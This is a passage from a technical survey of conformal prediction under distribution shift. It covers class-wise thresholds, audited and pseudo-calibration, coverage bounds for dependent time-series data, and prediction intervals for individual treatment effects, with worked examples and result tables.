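Han and colleagues apply the binomial rule to each of K classes separately and divide the permitted risk among the classes. With 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence that every class reaches it, each class needs at least 74 labels for a finite threshold. Accurate thresholds need more labels, and the number per class must grow like (log K)/ε² to place all K thresholds within ε of their ideal values. No method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on that rate.

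Random sampling requires many labels to cover rare classes. With 345 classes, finite thresholds for all of them require at least 91 labels per class, or about 31,400 in total. Han and colleagues simulated drawing that many labels at random, with the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest, and found that on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

With few fresh labels per class, old thresholds can work better than new ones. Han and colleagues tested a classifier of 60 human actions on people it had not seen before. Class thresholds from the old data averaged 79% coverage in the worst tenth of classes, with 4.6 classes per set. Thresholds from 19 fresh labels per class averaged 76%, with 7.0 classes per set. Fresh thresholds overtook the old ones only at about 42 labels per class. Part of this result is noise, since the worst tenth always includes classes with unlucky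 thresholds. But the old thresholds did not indicate whether they would still work on new data. When the classifier moved to a dataset recorded with different sensors, they covered only 49% of cases overall and almost none in the worst class.

### Adding old data to a few fresh labels

A model trained on plentiful old data may still be good for most new cases. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the fresh labels to learn where it fails:

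1. Split the fresh labels into two halves.
2. On the first half, record whether the old model's top prediction was right, and train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the input and the old model's output.
3. Build new class probabilities. The old model's top class gets the audit model's estimate r that it is right, and the other classes share 1 − r, for example in proportion to how often each was the true class when the old model made that mistake.
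4. Compute scores from these probabilities and calibrate on the second half.

The second half was not used in training, so average coverage is at least 1 − α for any shift and any audit model. Plain recalibration has the same guarantee and uses all the labels for calibration. The audit is meant to improve coverage where the old model is unreliable.

A second version keeps the old model's scores but sets separate thresholds for cases above and below chosen values of r. Coverage then holds within the groups that the audit model defines. For the groups defined by the old model's true reliability, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

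1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the true group).

This guarantee is weak for small groups. If 10% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the guarantee for the unreliable group falls from 90% to 68%.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on two datasets. The first was simulated data with five classes, where a tenth of deployment cases had random labels. The second was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a tenth of the images strongly corrupted. Every method had average coverage close to 90%. The table gives coverage for the cases on which the old model was least reliable, with the average set size over all cases in brackets.

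| Data and number of fresh labels | Old model | Retrained model | Audited probabilities | Separate thresholds (r above or below 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 200 | 45.1% (1.2) | 81.1% (3.8) | 66.8% (1.9) | 56.2% (1.5) |
| Simulated, 2,000 | 46.5% (1.2) | 69.7% (2.3) | 86.8% (1.8) | 91.7% (1.9) |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 48.9% (2.0) | 90.6% (9.1) | 84.9% (3.9) | 78.0% (2.8) |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 45.8% (1.9) | 81.0% (5.6) | 88.8% (3.5) | 70.4% (2.7) |

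Auditing clearly helps, but mostly by making the sets for difficult cases very large. On CIFAR-10, the sets built from audited probabilities contained about 8 of the 10 classes for the least reliable images. In the simulation, such large sets are correct, because a case with a random label needs 4.5 of the 5 classes on average for 90% coverage. Sets for easy cases also grew. With 2,000 labels, those for the most reliable photographs went from 1.5 to 2.5 classes. The retrained model was a weak comparison because it was trained on only half of the fresh labels. Fine-tuning the old model would probably have worked better.

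*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses the old scores directly. It takes the threshold from a large set of old or artificial data, but keeps it between two of the fresh scores. A setting β controls the width of this range. With 19 fresh labels, a very large old set, a 90% target and β = 0.2, the lower limit is the 16th smallest fresh score and there is no upper limit, so average coverage is at least 16/20 = 80%, however misleading the old data are.

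In the two-group example, this method covers about 81% of cases. The old threshold alone covers 71%, and ordinary calibration on the 19 labels covers 90%, though with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. After a large shift, borrowing old scores therefore makes little sense if there are enough fresh labels for a finite threshold, but it is more useful if there are too few. With eight labels, the ordinary threshold is infinite, while the combined one is finite and guarantees 78% coverage. Bashari and colleagues report smaller sets with as few as 15 fresh labels, both on photographs and on survey-style panel data, where older panels supplied the extra examples.

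Other methods blend old and fresh data. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) takes the threshold from a weighted mixture of old and fresh scores. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) uses old labels to model the distribution of the score given the input. It then averages that model over unlabelled deployment inputs and adjusts the result towards the distribution of the fresh scores. A tuning parameter λ sets the balance. When λ is zero, the method returns the ordinary threshold from the fresh labels, and when λ is very large, it relies on the old relation between inputs and scores. The method is meant to make set sizes vary less from one small calibration set to the next, and it requires the relation between inputs and scores to have changed little.

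### Calibrating on the model's own labels

When no true labels are available, pseudo-calibration uses the model's predictions instead. It labels each deployment input with the model's top class, computes the scores of these labels and sets the threshold as usual. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) analyse this method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*.

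The resulting threshold tends to be too low, because the top class always has the lowest score. Siahkali and colleagues score each class by its negative margin, which is the highest raw output among the other classes minus the class's own. Only the top class can have a negative score, so this threshold, if finite, gives sets with at most one class, apart from ties. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

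Their lower bound assumes that class proportions stay the same and that inputs within each class move only a limited distance. It has three steps:

1. A miss requires either that the top class scores above the threshold, which has probability at most α, or that the top class is wrong.
2. The probability of a wrong top class is at most the average ramp loss in deployment. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin of the true class is zero or less, and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of 1.
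3. Moving from the old data to deployment raises the average ramp loss by at most Lρ. Here L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with the input, and ρ is the Wasserstein distance between old and new inputs within a class, averaged over classes.

Hence

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (average ramp loss on old data) − Lρ.

With an 80% target, a ramp loss of 0.05 and Lρ = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is 65%. The user cannot determine ρ from unlabelled data, because ρ compares inputs within each true class. The user therefore needs another reason to believe that ρ is small, such as a physical limit on a sensor's error.

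To raise the threshold, Siahkali and colleagues replace the model's label with a random class wherever its predictions are too uncertain. They use labelled old data to choose the uncertainty cutoff, randomizing as few labels as possible while keeping coverage on that data at the target. Coverage in deployment is never lower than with the model's labels alone, but it may still miss the target.

They tested both versions on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), changing the images' appearance and adding noise. The table gives coverage at an 80% target, with average set size in brackets.

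| Images | Old labels | Model's labels | Partly random labels | Fresh true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild shift | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, severe | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
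| CIFAR-100, severe | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Recalibrating with the model's own labels improved on the old calibration data only for digits, where the classifier was most accurate. On CIFAR-100 it did much worse, because the old threshold allowed about five classes per set and the new one allowed at most one. Using partly random labels helped in every row, but coverage ranged from 53% to 93%, and a user without true labels could not tell where in that range their own coverage fell.

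*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) uses a different kind of unlabelled data, pairs of inputs that show the same case in the old and new settings. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanner could scan some patients on both machines. The method learns to convert old scans into new ones, converts the labelled old scans, and calibrates the new scanner's model on the results. This can work even when the two machines record different features, in which case likelihood-ratio weights can't be used. Coverage depends on how closely the scores of converted scans match those of real scans from the new machine.

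### Two worlds with the same inputs

No method can recover the correct threshold from unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. Suppose a bank wants prediction sets that cover 90% of frauds and 90% of legitimate payments. In deployment, 5% of payments come from a new app, and all of them have scores for "fraud" of at least 0.95, which means the model gives fraud a very low probability. Another 5% of payments are frauds of a familiar kind, and 90% of these score 0.6 or less.

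- In the first world, every payment from the app is legitimate. A threshold of 0.6 for "fraud" covers 90% of frauds.
- In the second world, every payment from the app is fraudulent. Half of all frauds now score 0.95 or more, so the same threshold covers only 45% of them.

The old labelled data and the new inputs are identical in both worlds, so any method without deployment labels must treat the app's payments the same way in both. To cover 90% of frauds in the second world, it must include "fraud" in the sets for at least 80% of these payments, even if it covers every fraud of the familiar kind. It will then also include "fraud" in those sets in the first world, where none of them needs it.

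The bank's two worlds are an example of the construction by Han and colleagues mentioned in the first section. Their theorem shows that such a pair exists for any old distribution, any distribution of new inputs and any class, provided there are two separate regions of inputs, both with positive probability, and the class's scores throughout one region exceed the threshold that would suit the other by at least γ. The correct thresholds in the two worlds then differ by at least γ, and the unnecessary increase in average set size is at least a fixed amount, even for randomized methods. In the bank's case, this minimum is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 classes per payment.

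The theorem sets no limit on coverage itself, since a set that contains every class always contains the true one, but reaching the desired coverage requires larger sets.

Garg and colleagues prove a parallel result for accuracy. With no restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled data are enough to estimate its accuracy if and only if the assumed type of shift, the old distribution and the new inputs together determine the new distribution of labels given inputs.

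Labeling a few well-chosen cases can rule out many of these possibilities. Checking ten of the app's payments would show which of the two worlds the bank is in, whereas ten payments drawn at random would have a 60% chance of including none from the app. If the bank later calibrates on a sample with extra payments from the app, it must weight the labels as in the tax-audit example.

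## Time series and other dependent data

Fresh labels restore the coverage guarantee only if they are exchangeable with later cases, and successive readings from a power grid or a stock market rarely are. Decaying weights and online adjustments address changes in the distribution. Readings can also depend on one another when their distribution is stable, but this does surprisingly little harm to average coverage if the dependence fades quickly relative to the length of the calibration set.

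### Stationarity and mixing

A series Z₁, Z₂, … is stationary if (Zₜ, …, Zₜ₊ₘ) and (Zₜ₊ₖ, …, Zₜ₊ₘ₊ₖ) have the same joint distribution for all t, m and k. Stationarity is weaker than exchangeability because it requires the joint distribution to stay the same when the series is shifted in time, but not when its terms are reordered.

The β-mixing coefficient β(a) measures the dependence between the part of a series up to time 0 and the part from time a onwards. It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the two parts and the one they would have if they were independent. The series is β-mixing if β(a) approaches zero as a grows. Many standard models have this property, including stationary autoregressive models, in which each value is a multiple of the last plus noise.

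Suppose hard cases in the two-group example make up 10% of the total both before and after deployment, but arrive in spells. A hard case follows another hard case with probability 0.91 and a routine case with probability 0.01, so a spell lasts about 11 cases on average. The autocorrelation of group membership is 0.9ᵏ at k steps. For the scores, β(a) is at most 0.18 × 0.9ᵃ, which is about 0.16 for neighbouring cases, 0.02 at a distance of 20 and 0.001 at 50.

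### Why the ordinary threshold nearly works

The threshold depends on the share of calibration scores below each level. This share is an average, so for a stationary mixing series it converges to the true probability, though more slowly than for independent data. The new case depends strongly on the last few calibration scores, but a few scores among a thousand have little effect on the threshold.

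For averages, the usual effective sample size is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) when the autocorrelation at k steps is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 points are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. That figure is too low for the threshold in this example, where the relevant autocorrelation is that of hits and misses. It is only about 0.2 at one step, because the threshold of 0.947 covers almost half of hard cases. The 1,000 cases are therefore equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the coverage of one threshold has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, compared with just under 1 if all 1,000 cases were independent.

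A good model can also remove the dependence between scores. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the last plus independent noise. If the model predicts 0.9 times the last value, its errors are just the noise, so the 1,000 calibration scores are independent and the effective sample size is the full 1,000.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, simulated autoregressive series with 500 calibration points and models that used the last 11 values. With a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for autoregressive coefficients up to 0.99. Their preprint, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022), reports coverage of 81% at a coefficient of 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. At 0.999, the correlation between values takes on the order of 1,000 steps to fade, so the 1,000 training points probably covered only part of the series' range.

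### Two bounds on the loss

Oliveira and colleagues prove that split conformal prediction on dependent data satisfies

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_train.

The first two penalties, ε_cal and δ_cal, concern the calibration set. For any threshold that depends only on the training data, the share of calibration scores below it is within ε_cal of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ_cal. The third penalty accounts for the new case's dependence on the training data. For a stationary mixing series, it is the mixing coefficient β at the time gap between the training data and the new case, and it is negligible if a long calibration set separates the two.

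The main work is to find ε_cal, and the proof does this with separated blocks.

1. Drop the first few calibration scores, which depend most on the training data.
2. Cut the rest into 2m blocks of a consecutive scores each, and put the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks into two collections.
3. Within each collection, neighbouring blocks are a steps apart. Treating them as independent changes any probability by at most about mβ(a).
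4. Apply Bernstein's inequality to each collection.

Longer blocks are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them. The proof uses the block length that best balances these two effects, and the user never has to choose one. The resulting ε_cal shrinks roughly like 1/√n when the dependence fades quickly.

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove a faster rate. For a stationary series and a score function fixed in advance that uses only the current case,

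coverage ≥ 1 − α − τ/(n + 1) − 2β(τ)

for every gap τ, where β(τ) now refers to parts of the series with τ cases between them. Their argument replaces the single swap in the bound of Barber and colleagues, which can leave visible breaks in a time series, with an exchange of whole stretches.

1. Pick any position k in the series of n + 1 scores. Delete τ consecutive scores from the middle so that the last k scores form a separate stretch, ending with the new score.
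2. Build a second series from the first k scores and a later stretch, again with τ scores missing between them, and put the first k at the end. Now the k-th score comes last.
3. Both series consist of two nearly independent stretches of the same lengths, so their distributions differ by at most 2β(τ). (If k is too large to leave two stretches, stationarity makes the distributions equal.)
4. Deleting τ scores changes the level of a quantile by at most τ/(n + 1). Apart from these two errors, the new score is therefore at or below the 1 − α quantile of all the scores at least as often as the k-th score is.
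5. Average over all k. By definition, at least a share 1 − α of the scores are at or below their own 1 − α quantile.

The table applies both bounds to the two groups arriving in spells, with the best choice of blocks and gap.

| Calibration cases | Loss allowed by Oliveira and colleagues | Loss allowed by Barber and Pananjady |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 50 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | About 15 points | 0.7 points |
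| 100,000 | About 4 points | 0.1 points |

The first bound is much looser because it limits how far a single threshold can deviate and counts all of that deviation as lost coverage, although most of it cancels in marginal coverage. The deviation shrinks only at the rate 1/√n. Oliveira and colleagues have a second theorem for coverage over a whole test period, which the faster bound does not address.

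In a simulation with a known regression function and errors that were moving sums of t + 1 noise terms, Barber and Pananjady found that coverage loss was roughly proportional to t/n, as their bound predicts. They also prove that no bound of this form can be smaller by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses an unusual series whose scores are independent except that, with a small probability, they rise at every step. When they do, the newest score is the highest and the prediction set misses it. The dependence in this series never fades with distance, so the example tests only the β term, not the τ/n term.

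If the model uses the last L values, the loss grows by about L/n. If the calibration set directly follows the training data, its first scores depend on the fitted model, which adds a further term that also shrinks with distance.

### Temperatures around the world

The largest test of the unmodified method used two-week average temperatures at 7,512 points on a global grid. Oliveira and colleagues predicted each temperature as the average for the same date over the previous 30 years, and calibrated on errors for that date in earlier years. From 2009 to 2022, coverage averaged 90.9% against a 90% target, with intervals 9.6°C wide. Weights that decayed with age and distance narrowed the intervals by about 3%, with 90.0% coverage, but the weighted runs averaged 1,885 minutes instead of 3.

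Coverage varied widely around this average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across locations. Each date had a single threshold for the whole globe, although temperatures are much steadier in some places than in others. The distance weights did not reduce this spread, but a method that adjusted the level separately at each location reduced it to 9 points, with slightly wider intervals.

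### Block permutations for several steps ahead

A shop that wants a prediction set for the next seven days of sales needs to treat the week as a unit. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, test each candidate sequence of seven daily sales figures as a whole.

1. Append the candidate week to the record and fit the model to all of it.
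2. Score the last week, for example by the sum of its seven absolute errors.
3. Rotate the record a week at a time, so that every week takes a turn in last place, and compute the score each time.
4. Keep the candidate if more than a share α of these scores are at least as large as its own.

Unlike a full shuffle, rotation keeps neighbouring days together. With a 90% coverage target, the method needs at least nine past weeks before it can exclude any candidate value. Rotating by a day instead of a week gives seven times as many comparisons, though they overlap.

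Coverage is exact in finite samples if the data are exchangeable. For dependent data it is approximate, and the proof requires the true errors to be strongly mixing and the model's errors to approach them as the sample grows. Strong mixing is a weaker condition than β-mixing because it compares the probabilities of one past and one future event at a time instead of whole distributions. The requirement on the model is a disadvantage, since the two bounds above hold for any model.

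In the main simulation, Chernozhukov and colleagues fitted a lasso regression with 100 inputs to series of 100 and 200 points, with error autocorrelations from 0 to 0.95. Over 2,000 runs, coverage stayed very close to the 90% target except at very high autocorrelations. They forecast only one step ahead, with blocks of length one. Because the lasso ignores the order of the data, rotation puts each error in the test position once, and the method is identical to ordinary full conformal prediction. The simulation is good evidence that dependence does little harm, but it does not test whether longer blocks help.

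### Ensembles with updated residuals

Split conformal prediction sets data aside for calibration, which is a drawback when a series is short. EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), introduced by Xu and Xie (2020) in *Conformal prediction for time series*, needs no separate calibration set. It trains many models on random resamples of the data. For each training point, it averages the predictions of the models that were not trained on that point and records the error of the average. The quantiles of these errors give the interval around each new forecast. As outcomes arrive, EnbPI replaces the oldest errors with new ones, without retraining the models.

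The theory assumes that each answer equals f(x) plus an error, that the errors are independent or strongly mixing with a stable distribution, and that the model converges to f. Coverage then reaches the target at every input, but only in the limit. Even with independent errors, a perfect model and 1,000 training points, the first step of the proof guarantees only that the estimated error distribution is within 10 percentage points of the true one with a probability of at least 90%. The 2026 review *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* describes this as trading finite-sample validity for wider applicability and more efficient use of data.

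Updating the errors changes the width of the intervals but not the forecasts at their centre. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out that if the dynamics of a process change a lot, the original model will eventually stop describing it.

Oliveira and colleagues compared EnbPI with split conformal prediction on a noisy random walk around a ring of states, using random forests and a 90% coverage target. EnbPI covered 86.6% with an average width of 0.15, and split conformal prediction covered 91.4% with an average width of 0.34. They reached the same conclusion on fifteen other sequences. EnbPI may have fallen short of the target because leaving out a single point keeps its neighbours in the training data, which makes the recorded errors too small. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) modifies the jackknife, a related leave-one-out method,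 for time series.

### Letting recent errors set the width

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that EnbPI gives every input an interval of the same width at a given time. This can make coverage uneven. In the example of two groups arriving in spells, the threshold of 0.947 has 90% coverage overall, but it covers 94% of the cases that follow a routine case and only 52% of those that follow a hard one. Coverage would be 90% in both situations with a threshold of 0.90 after a routine case and 1.78 after a hard one.

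*Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) describes SPCI, a refinement of EnbPI that predicts the quantiles of the next error with a random forest. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) describes KOWCPI, which instead takes weighted quantiles of past errors. KOWCPI compares the last w errors with every earlier run of w errors. The more similar an earlier run is, the more weight the error that followed it gets.

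If the errors are stationary and strongly mixing and their distribution is smooth, coverage given the current input approaches the target as the number of errors n grows. With the best bandwidth, the main error term shrinks like n to the power −2/(w + 4), so halving it requires about 6 times as many errors for w = 1 and 128 times as many for w = 10. A finite-sample bound on the marginal gap also exists, but it contains ideal weights that nobody can compute.

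The table shows coverage at a 90% target on three real series, with average width in brackets. Every method used a random forest of ten trees.

| Method | Electricity | Wind speed | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 87% (0.30) | 86% (8.20) | 89% (142) |
| EnbPI | 93% (0.36) | 92% (5.25) | 87% (106) |
| SPCI | 90% (0.29) | 94% (2.61) | 92% (84) |
| KOWCPI | 90% (0.22) | 91% (2.41) | 90% (49) |

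The reductions in interval width are large, especially for solar radiation, whose variability changes sharply over time. The differences in coverage are less reliable. The wind data cover one week at 15-minute intervals, so the fifth used for testing contains only about 134 readings, and the coverage estimate would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points even if the readings were independent. KOWCPI also has brief lapses in coverage when conditions change abruptly, which Lee, Xu and Xie attribute to its fast adaptation.

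A sensible approach is to start with split conformal prediction and move to these methods if its intervals are too wide or its misses cluster.

### Dependence within groups and across space

Rows from one machine, as in the jet-engine data, are also dependent. Suppose a calibration set has 200 rows from each of 100 engines, and hits and misses on the same engine have a correlation of 0.3. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 20,000/(1 + 199 × 0.3), or about 330. Adding rows from the same engines could never raise it above 333, but doubling the number of engines would double it.

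For spatial data, distance replaces time, as in the temperature experiment. *Leave a Window Out* cites work by Jiang and Xie (2026) that extends the sequential methods to spatial dependence.

### When mixing fails, and how to notice

The conditions apply to the scores, so a trend in the raw series does no harm if the model follows it. If the model misses the trend, its errors grow and the old scores give too low a threshold. Oliveira and colleagues extend their bound to this situation by adding the total variation distance between the distributions of the new case and a randomly chosen calibration case.

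Seasonal effects don't fade over time, because seasons recur predictably. If the hard cases in the two-group example all came in the same five weeks of each year, a threshold calibrated on several full years of data would have close to 90% coverage over the year but only 47% in those weeks. Calibrating on the same season of earlier years, as in the temperature experiment, avoids this drop in coverage.

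Regime changes, like spells of hard cases, do not harm average coverage if the calibration set contains many of them. A pandemic that occurs once can harm it, because the calibration set contains no earlier example. Long memory is a subtler problem. If the autocorrelation at lag k falls only as 1/√k, 100 times as much data provides only about 10 times as much information.

A plot of the model's errors over time can reveal a trend or a change in spread. Xu and Xie suggest checking the errors for autocorrelation. Checking the scores is also useful, because absolute errors can be dependent even when signed errors look independent. For example, the direction of a market's next move may be almost unpredictable while large moves still follow large moves. Oliveira and colleagues studied minute-by-minute data for the euro, oil and US shares. Even when they computed thresholds from volatile minutes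 alone, coverage in those minutes was 87–89% with 500 calibration points and 89–90% with 5,000.

Rolling coverage, the share of the last m prediction sets that contain the true value, shows whether misses cluster. With m = 50 and independent misses, it would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points around 90%. When hard cases come in runs, the standard deviation is 8.7 points. Dips that soon recover suggest dependence that fades, while a lasting fall suggests that the distribution has shifted. A plot of rolling coverage cannot distinguish the two when the dips last almost as long as the record.

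## Intervals for counterfactuals, treatment effects and untried policies

A doctor may want to predict how a patient would respond to a drug. The only relevant records come from people who took it, and doctors seldom choose those people at random. But if the records contain everything that influenced the choice, treated people differ from the whole population only in the distribution of their inputs. Predicting the response is then a covariate-shift problem, and weighted conformal prediction applies.

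### Treatment as a covariate shift

Let T be 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The data include only the outcome that matches T, and the other is the counterfactual. The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x receives treatment.

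The argument needs three assumptions:

- **Strong ignorability.** Among people with the same inputs, treatment is independent of both potential outcomes.
- **Overlap.** The propensity score is above 0 and below 1 for everyone.
- **No interference.** One person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

Under strong ignorability, Y(1) has the same distribution for treated people with inputs x as for all people with inputs x. By Bayes' rule, the density of x among the treated is p(x)e(x)/P(T = 1), where p is its density in the whole population. The likelihood ratio is therefore

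w(x) = P(T = 1) / e(x).

The constant cancels, so the weight is 1/e(x). Propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 give weights of 1.25 and 5, so the second weight is four times as large as the first. Lei and Candès also derive weights for predicting outcomes in only one treatment group.

| People to predict for | Weight for Y(1), calibrated on the treated | Weight for Y(0), calibrated on the untreated |
|---|---|---|
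| Everyone | 1/e(x) | 1/(1 − e(x)) |
| The treated | 1 | e(x)/(1 − e(x)) |
| The untreated | (1 − e(x))/e(x) | 1 |

The two-group example applies here if half of all patients are hard cases and doctors treat 90% of routine patients but only 10% of hard ones. Then half of all patients receive treatment, and 10% of those treated are hard cases. The weights are again 0.56 for routine patients and 5 for hard ones, and the weighted threshold of 1.6 raises coverage of Y(1) from 71% to 90%.

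Very small propensities produce large weights, so finite prediction sets require more calibration data. If half of all patients receive treatment, a patient with a propensity of 0.01 has a likelihood ratio of 50, and a finite 90% set for that patient needs about 450 treated calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (Souto and Diamantis, 2026) describes one way to avoid large weights, which is to predict for a population weighted by e(x)(1 − e(x)). The weight of a treated example is then 1 − e(x), which never exceeds 1. But the coverage guarantee then applies mainly to the kinds of patients whom doctors sometimes treat and sometimes do not.

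### Quantile regression with propensity weights

The method of Lei and Candès has four steps, given here for Y(1) and a 90% target.

1. On training data, estimate the propensity score and the 5% and 95% quantiles of Y(1) at each input.
2. Score each treated calibration example by how far its outcome lies outside these two quantiles. An outcome between them gets a negative score.
3. Find the weighted threshold η, using the weights 1/e(x).
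4. For a new person, widen the estimated quantile range by η at each end, or narrow it if η is negative.

In a randomized trial, the designers set the propensity score, so coverage is at least 90% in finite samples even if the quantile estimates are badly wrong. Ordinary conformal prediction is enough if everyone has the same chance of treatment, because the weights are then equal, but the weights are necessary if the chance varies, for example with age. The guarantee also requires participants to take the treatment they are assigned.

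In an observational study the propensity score is estimated, so the earlier bound for estimated weights applies. Lei and Candès also prove a doubly robust guarantee, which says that coverage in large samples is at least the target if either the propensity score or the outcome quantiles are estimated accurately.

An accurate propensity score gives nearly correct weights. If the estimated quantiles are accurate instead, 90% of scores are at or below zero at every input. Reweighting the inputs cannot change that share, so η is close to zero even with the wrong weights. The interval therefore stays close to the true quantile range and has about 90% coverage at nearly every input. The estimated weights must not be so extreme that a few examples determine η. If both estimates are wrong, this result does not guarantee 90% coverage.

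The simulations with 10 or 100 inputs, described earlier for their estimated weights, also compared this method with Causal Forest, X-learner and BART. Causal Forest and X-learner estimate the average effect among people with the same inputs. Their intervals were not designed to cover individual effects and did so poorly, but they also missed the average effect too often in all eight scenarios. BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees, covered individual effects well when the noise was constant but fell short when it varied with the inputs, especially if the inputs were correlated. The conformal method met its 95% coverage target throughout. With BART as its quantile model and constant noise, its intervals were almost as short as the ideal length of 3.92.

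An interval for the average treatment effect shrinks with more data, which makes it worse as an interval for individual effects. Souto and Diamantis prove that its coverage of individual effects falls to zero as it shrinks, unless a positive share of people have exactly the average effect.

### When both outcomes are missing

For a treated person, Y(1) is observed, so an interval for Y(0) is enough to give an interval for the treatment effect. If a patient's blood pressure after treatment is 130 and the 90% interval without treatment is 135 to 155, the 90% interval for the effect is −25 to −5. The weights should be those for treated people, e(x)/(1 − e(x)).

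For a new patient, neither the treated nor the untreated outcome has been observed. The simplest way to get an interval for the treatment effect is to build a 95% interval for each outcome and take every possible difference between a treated value and an untreated value. The chance that at least one interval misses its outcome is at most 10%, so the resulting interval covers the effect at least 90% of the time, but its width is the sum of the two widths.

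This width is hard to reduce because the data never include both outcomes for the same person. Suppose that, among people with the same inputs, each outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far an interval must extend on each side of the average effect to cover 90% of individual effects.

| Relation between Y(1) and Y(0) | Distance on each side |
|---|---|
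| The effect is the same for everyone | 0 |
| Independent | 2.33 |
| Exactly opposite deviations | 3.29 |
| Unknown | 3.92 |

The last row is the simple method, and no shorter interval centred on the average effect is safe without a further assumption. Suppose the people with the highest 5% of Y(1) values have the lowest 5% of Y(0) values, and those with the lowest 5% of Y(1) values have the highest 5% of Y(0) values. The outcomes can then be paired so that exactly 10% of effects lie 3.92 or more from the average. Even a trial with a million participants could not rule out this pairing. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure the coverage of individual effects, even with fresh data.

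Lei and Candès also offer a nested method that often gives shorter intervals. It splits the data in two and uses the first half to build an interval for the missing outcome of each person in the second half. It then takes the difference between this interval and the person's observed outcome to get an interval for the treatment effect, and fits a model to predict the endpoints of these effect intervals from the inputs. A second conformal step restores the coverage guarantee. On partly simulated data from a schools programme about attitudes to learning, both the simple method and the nested method with the second step had coverage above the 95% target. Without the second step, the nested intervals were much shorter and still reached the target, although no theorem guarantees that coverage.

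Coverage can also vary widely between patients, even when the average meets the target. In simulations in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) found that one method with a 90% target covered 94.5% of effects on average but only 62.3% in the worst band of inputs. Their own method gives more weight to calibration examples similar to the new person and doesn't need a propensity model. In simulations with 20 inputs, it covered 98% of effects in the worst band, compared with 58–87% for methods that don't weight by similarity. Its intervals were about as long as theirs, but 4.7% were infinite, which accounts for part of the improvement.

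### Several treatments and sets with gaps

With more than two treatments, a user may ask how people who received treatment t would have responded to treatment a. The calibration data come from the people who received a, so the weight is the density of the inputs in group t divided by their density in group a. This weight is proportional to the ratio of the two propensities, but a classifier that separates many treatments can give some of them probabilities near zero, which makes the weights extreme.

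*Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (Ge, Li and Zhao, 2026) instead estimates the ratio directly, with a penalized kernel version of the least-squares method described earlier. It also replaces the quantile score with one based on the estimated density of the outcome, which lets a prediction set have gaps. Suppose a drug has no effect on half of patients and raises a measurement by 10 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. The interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile has length 12.6 and includes many values that almost never occur. Two intervals around 0 and 10 also cover 90%, with a total length of 6.6.

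Ge and colleagues prove that their sets approach the smallest possible ones in large samples if ignorability and some regularity conditions hold. In their experiments, coverage was close to the target, and the sets were shorter than quantile-based intervals when outcomes had several peaks. *Conformal Inference of Individual Treatment Effects Using Conditional Density Estimates* (2025) also uses density estimates, to compare a single treatment with none. A density is harder to estimate than two quantiles, so the extra work may bring little benefit when outcomes have one peak.

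### Hidden causes of treatment

Strong ignorability fails if doctors reserve a drug for patients who look very ill and do not record that judgement. Patients with the same records then differ in ways that affect both treatment and outcome, which is called hidden confounding. We cannot tell from the observed data whether this has happened. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) addresses a different problem, runtime confounding, in which the old records contain the relevant inputs but the new patient's record does not.

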